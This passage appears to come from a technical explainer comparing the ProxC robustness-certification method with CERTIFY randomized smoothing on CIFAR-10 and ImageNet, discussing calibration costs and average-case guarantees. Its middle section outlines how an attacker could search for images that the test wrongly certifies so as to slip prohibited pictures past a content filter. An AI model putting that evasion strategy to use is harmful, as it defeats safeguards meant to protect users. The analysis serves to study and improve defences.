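Tightening the limit greatly reduces the number of approvals. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, lowering it from 5% to 2% reduced the certified ratio from 47.3% to 29.6%, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.7%. Matching CERTIFY's 0.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.14 would take at least 2,660 calibration images. With that many, λ would have to be high enough to reject every calibration image that lacks a certificate, and the limit would still hold only on average.

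### Is an average guarantee enough?

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that computing a full certificate for every input is wasteful because most inputs a system receives are clean. They recommend ProxC for tasks where an occasional error is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets, monitoring a model's robustness, or filtering large volumes of content. A service can also use it to choose which inputs to pass on to the full certificate. In these uses, the alternative may be no certificates at all, since 2,000 passes per input would take too long.

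The 5% limit is conservative because it assumes that an attacker makes the worst possible change to every image. If attackers alter only 1% of images, chosen at random, false approvals make up at most 0.05% of the total.

Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the adversary does not control which clean images the system receives, and they acknowledge that the error can exceed the limit in small regions of the data and in rare classes. But an attacker who wants to get a prohibited picture past a content filter can try many pictures and keep one that the test wrongly approves. If attackers choose all their images this way, every attacked image could be wrongly approved without breaking the guarantee.

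A false certificate from CERTIFY is unlikely to recur, because each run draws new noise. ProxC also draws new noise, but if the network gives the wrong label a high probability on most noisy copies of an image, that image will pass the test nearly every time, so the attacker needs to find it only once.

Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would stop the errors from concentrating on a few classes. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, this would take at least 36 calibration images for each of the 1,000 classes, or 72 million forward passes at 2,000 per image. Per-class thresholds would not protect a smaller group within a class, such as pictures of dogs in snow, unless the user also calibrated for that group.
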